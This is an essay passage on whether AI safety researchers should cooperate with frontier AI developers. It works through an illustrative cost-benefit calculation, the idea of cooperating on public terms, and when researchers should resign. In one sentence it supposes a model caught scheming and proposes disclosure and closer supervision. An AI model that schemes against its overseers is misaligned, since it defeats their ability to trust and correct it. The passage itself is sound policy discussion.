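People who prefer to keep their distance can also argue that pressure works better than persuasion. Campaigns to make companies stop selling eggs from caged hens are an encouraging precedent. Early in his time at Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith studied the effects of the campaigns it had funded and was astonished by the numbers. But campaigners can fairly easily check whether a farm still uses cages, whereas outsiders often can't tell whether a developer has installed a safeguard properly. A company under pressure might therefore promise a safeguard and install a poor version.

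Law is the stronger alternative, and Karnofsky himself sees no way to reduce the risk to a low level unless government policy plays an important part. But lawmakers need to know what to require. Current laws leave the choice of safeguards largely to developers, partly because nobody else knows enough to specify them. Researchers who have worked with developers can help supply that knowledge, so regulation depends partly on cooperation.

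### When cooperation does more good than harm

A small calculation shows how the arguments about adoption and acceleration fit together. Suppose a researcher is considering whether to develop a safeguard with a company. The expected benefit is the chance that the company adopts the safeguard, multiplied by the risk it would then remove. From this the researcher has to subtract the risk added by faster development:

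net reduction in risk = chance of adoption × risk removed − risk added

The figures below are illustrative. Risk is measured in percentage points, so removing 2 points could mean lowering the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 8%.

| Case | Chance of adoption | Risk removed if adopted | Risk added | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30% | 2 points | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |
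| Adoption is less likely | 10% | 2 points | 0.4 points | −0.2 points |
| The safeguard is weaker | 30% | 1 point | 0.4 points | −0.1 points |
| Development speeds up more | 30% | 2 points | 0.8 points | −0.2 points |
| The safeguard has little commercial use | 10% | 2 points | 0.05 points | 0.15 points |

Cooperation helps only if the chance that the company adopts the safeguard is greater than the risk the work adds divided by the risk the safeguard would remove. With the starting figures, this threshold is 0.4 divided by 2, or 20%. If the work adds more risk than the safeguard could remove, the threshold is above 100%, and even certain adoption would not make cooperation worthwhile.

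The ratio is probably close to zero for a filter that removes dangerous biology from the training data, because the filter doesn't help anyone build a more capable model. Such work can be worth doing even if developers are unlikely to adopt it. The ratio could be much higher for a method like reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made chatbots far more useful to customers.

Companies most readily adopt safety methods that improve their products, but these also tend to add the most risk because they are the most likely to speed up development. A researcher who looks only for ideas that developers will like may therefore choose the wrong ones. The best candidates are safeguards that require very little of the company and give it no commercial advantage, such as not basing a model's training rewards on its written reasoning.

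The calculation also overstates the benefit of cooperation if it ignores the chance that the company would have used the safeguard anyway. If a developer has a 25% chance of adopting a published method on its own and a 30% chance after working with its inventor, cooperation adds only 5 percentage points, and the researcher should use that figure. The researcher should likewise count only the acceleration that the partnership causes, leaving out any that would have followed from publishing the method.

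### Cooperating on stated terms

A third position, between full cooperation and keeping apart, is to work with a developer on published terms, report publicly whether the company keeps them, and leave if it doesn't. The open letter on embedded evaluators that more than 100 researchers signed in 2026 is an example of such terms for organisations. For individuals, 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* similarly says that some of these jobs may be the best option for some readers and others extremely harmful, and that anyone who takes one should be willing to leave. 80,000 Hours first published the guide in June 2023. Introducing a new version, 80,000 Hours and Koehler (2024) said that events at the companies had made the organisation more concerned by May 2024.

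Good terms are ones that outsiders or employees can check. AI Lab Watch lists precautions worth taking even if competitors don't, and some of them would make useful terms. If a company catches one of its models scheming, it should tell everyone, then either stop using the model or supervise it much more closely. It should decide in advance which warning signs will trigger which precautions. It should also let staff discuss their views on risk in public, as long as they don't reveal confidential information. Employees would quickly notice if the company broke this last rule. AI Lab Watch would ask less responsible companies mainly for transparency, which seems sensible because a company that ignores safety is unlikely to accept a long list of demands.

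Terms have little force unless the developer believes that the other side would leave. Money is the most obvious obstacle to leaving. Carlsmith plans to live so that he could give up his salary and lose the value of his shares without hardship. That makes his willingness to leave more believable than that of someone with a large mortgage and unvested shares. For an organisation, the equivalent is enough funding from elsewhere to survive losing a partner.

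It also helps for researchers to say in advance what would make them leave, but clear conditions are hard to set. An interviewer asked Karnofsky what would make him halt development if he ran an AI company. He said he would stop if an AI could cause unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, but he would not name a level of capability. In less clear cases, he would ask whether a pause would persuade governments and competitors to act or only make them laugh. This is a thoughtful answer, but it is not specific enough for others to check whether he kept to it.

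Most cases are also likely to be unclear. A critic of Carlsmith's shares doubted that it would ever be obvious, in any particular case, that humanity's survival was at stake. Even honourable people find excuses when the evidence is ambiguous. Someone who waits for an unmistakable reason to leave may never leave, while the company gets a little more reckless each year. Fixed review dates could help. For example, a researcher could promise to publish an assessment every six months of whether the company had kept its terms, and to explain any decision to stay.

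Finally, a threat to leave only works if leaving would hurt the company. Karnofsky thinks competitors would celebrate if Anthropic withdrew from the race, and a manager might be just as glad to see a troublesome safety researcher go. When Sutskever and Leike resigned in 2024, OpenAI dissolved their team. A single resignation mostly removes a critic, unless the person can explain publicly why they left. Agreements not to criticise the company are therefore especially harmful, because they make resignations quieter and less damaging to the company. A threat is stronger if many people make it together, or if the company can't replace whoever leaves.

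Evaluators could gain this kind of strength by refusing to work with less than a shared minimum level of access, but so far they haven't. Transluce and Apollo both accepted narrow access for their first pilots, so OpenAI has learned that it can offer less than evaluators ask for and still find partners. The agreements planned for 2027 will give evaluators a chance to insist on more access.

### What the two sides really disagree about

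Researchers who work with developers and those who keep apart don't necessarily disagree about how dangerous AI is, or about what a sensible world would do. Carlsmith, who helps to design Claude, doesn't fit easily into either of the camps Tegmark described. He supports a well-designed global ban on superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. When asked why he hadn't signed the Future of Life Institute's statement calling for a ban, he said he was still thinking about its condition of strong public support and might yet sign.

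People disagree about what competitors would do if the cautious people left. Leaving would achieve little if Karnofsky is right that progress would barely slow, but it could achieve a lot if enough people at other companies are waiting for someone to go first. People also disagree about whether a developer would accept a crippling loss for the sake of safety, and Carlsmith himself is wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic doing so. A third disagreement is about how soon governments could impose binding limits. Someone who expects them within a few years has a good reason to campaign for them, while someone who expects them too late will want the best possible safeguards inside the companies building the technology now.

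The last disagreement is moral, and better evidence might not settle it. Some people think it is wrong to work for a company that puts everyone's life at risk without their consent, even if one's own work makes a disaster less likely. Carlsmith thinks it can be right, and says he would think so even if he believed the company did more harm than good overall.
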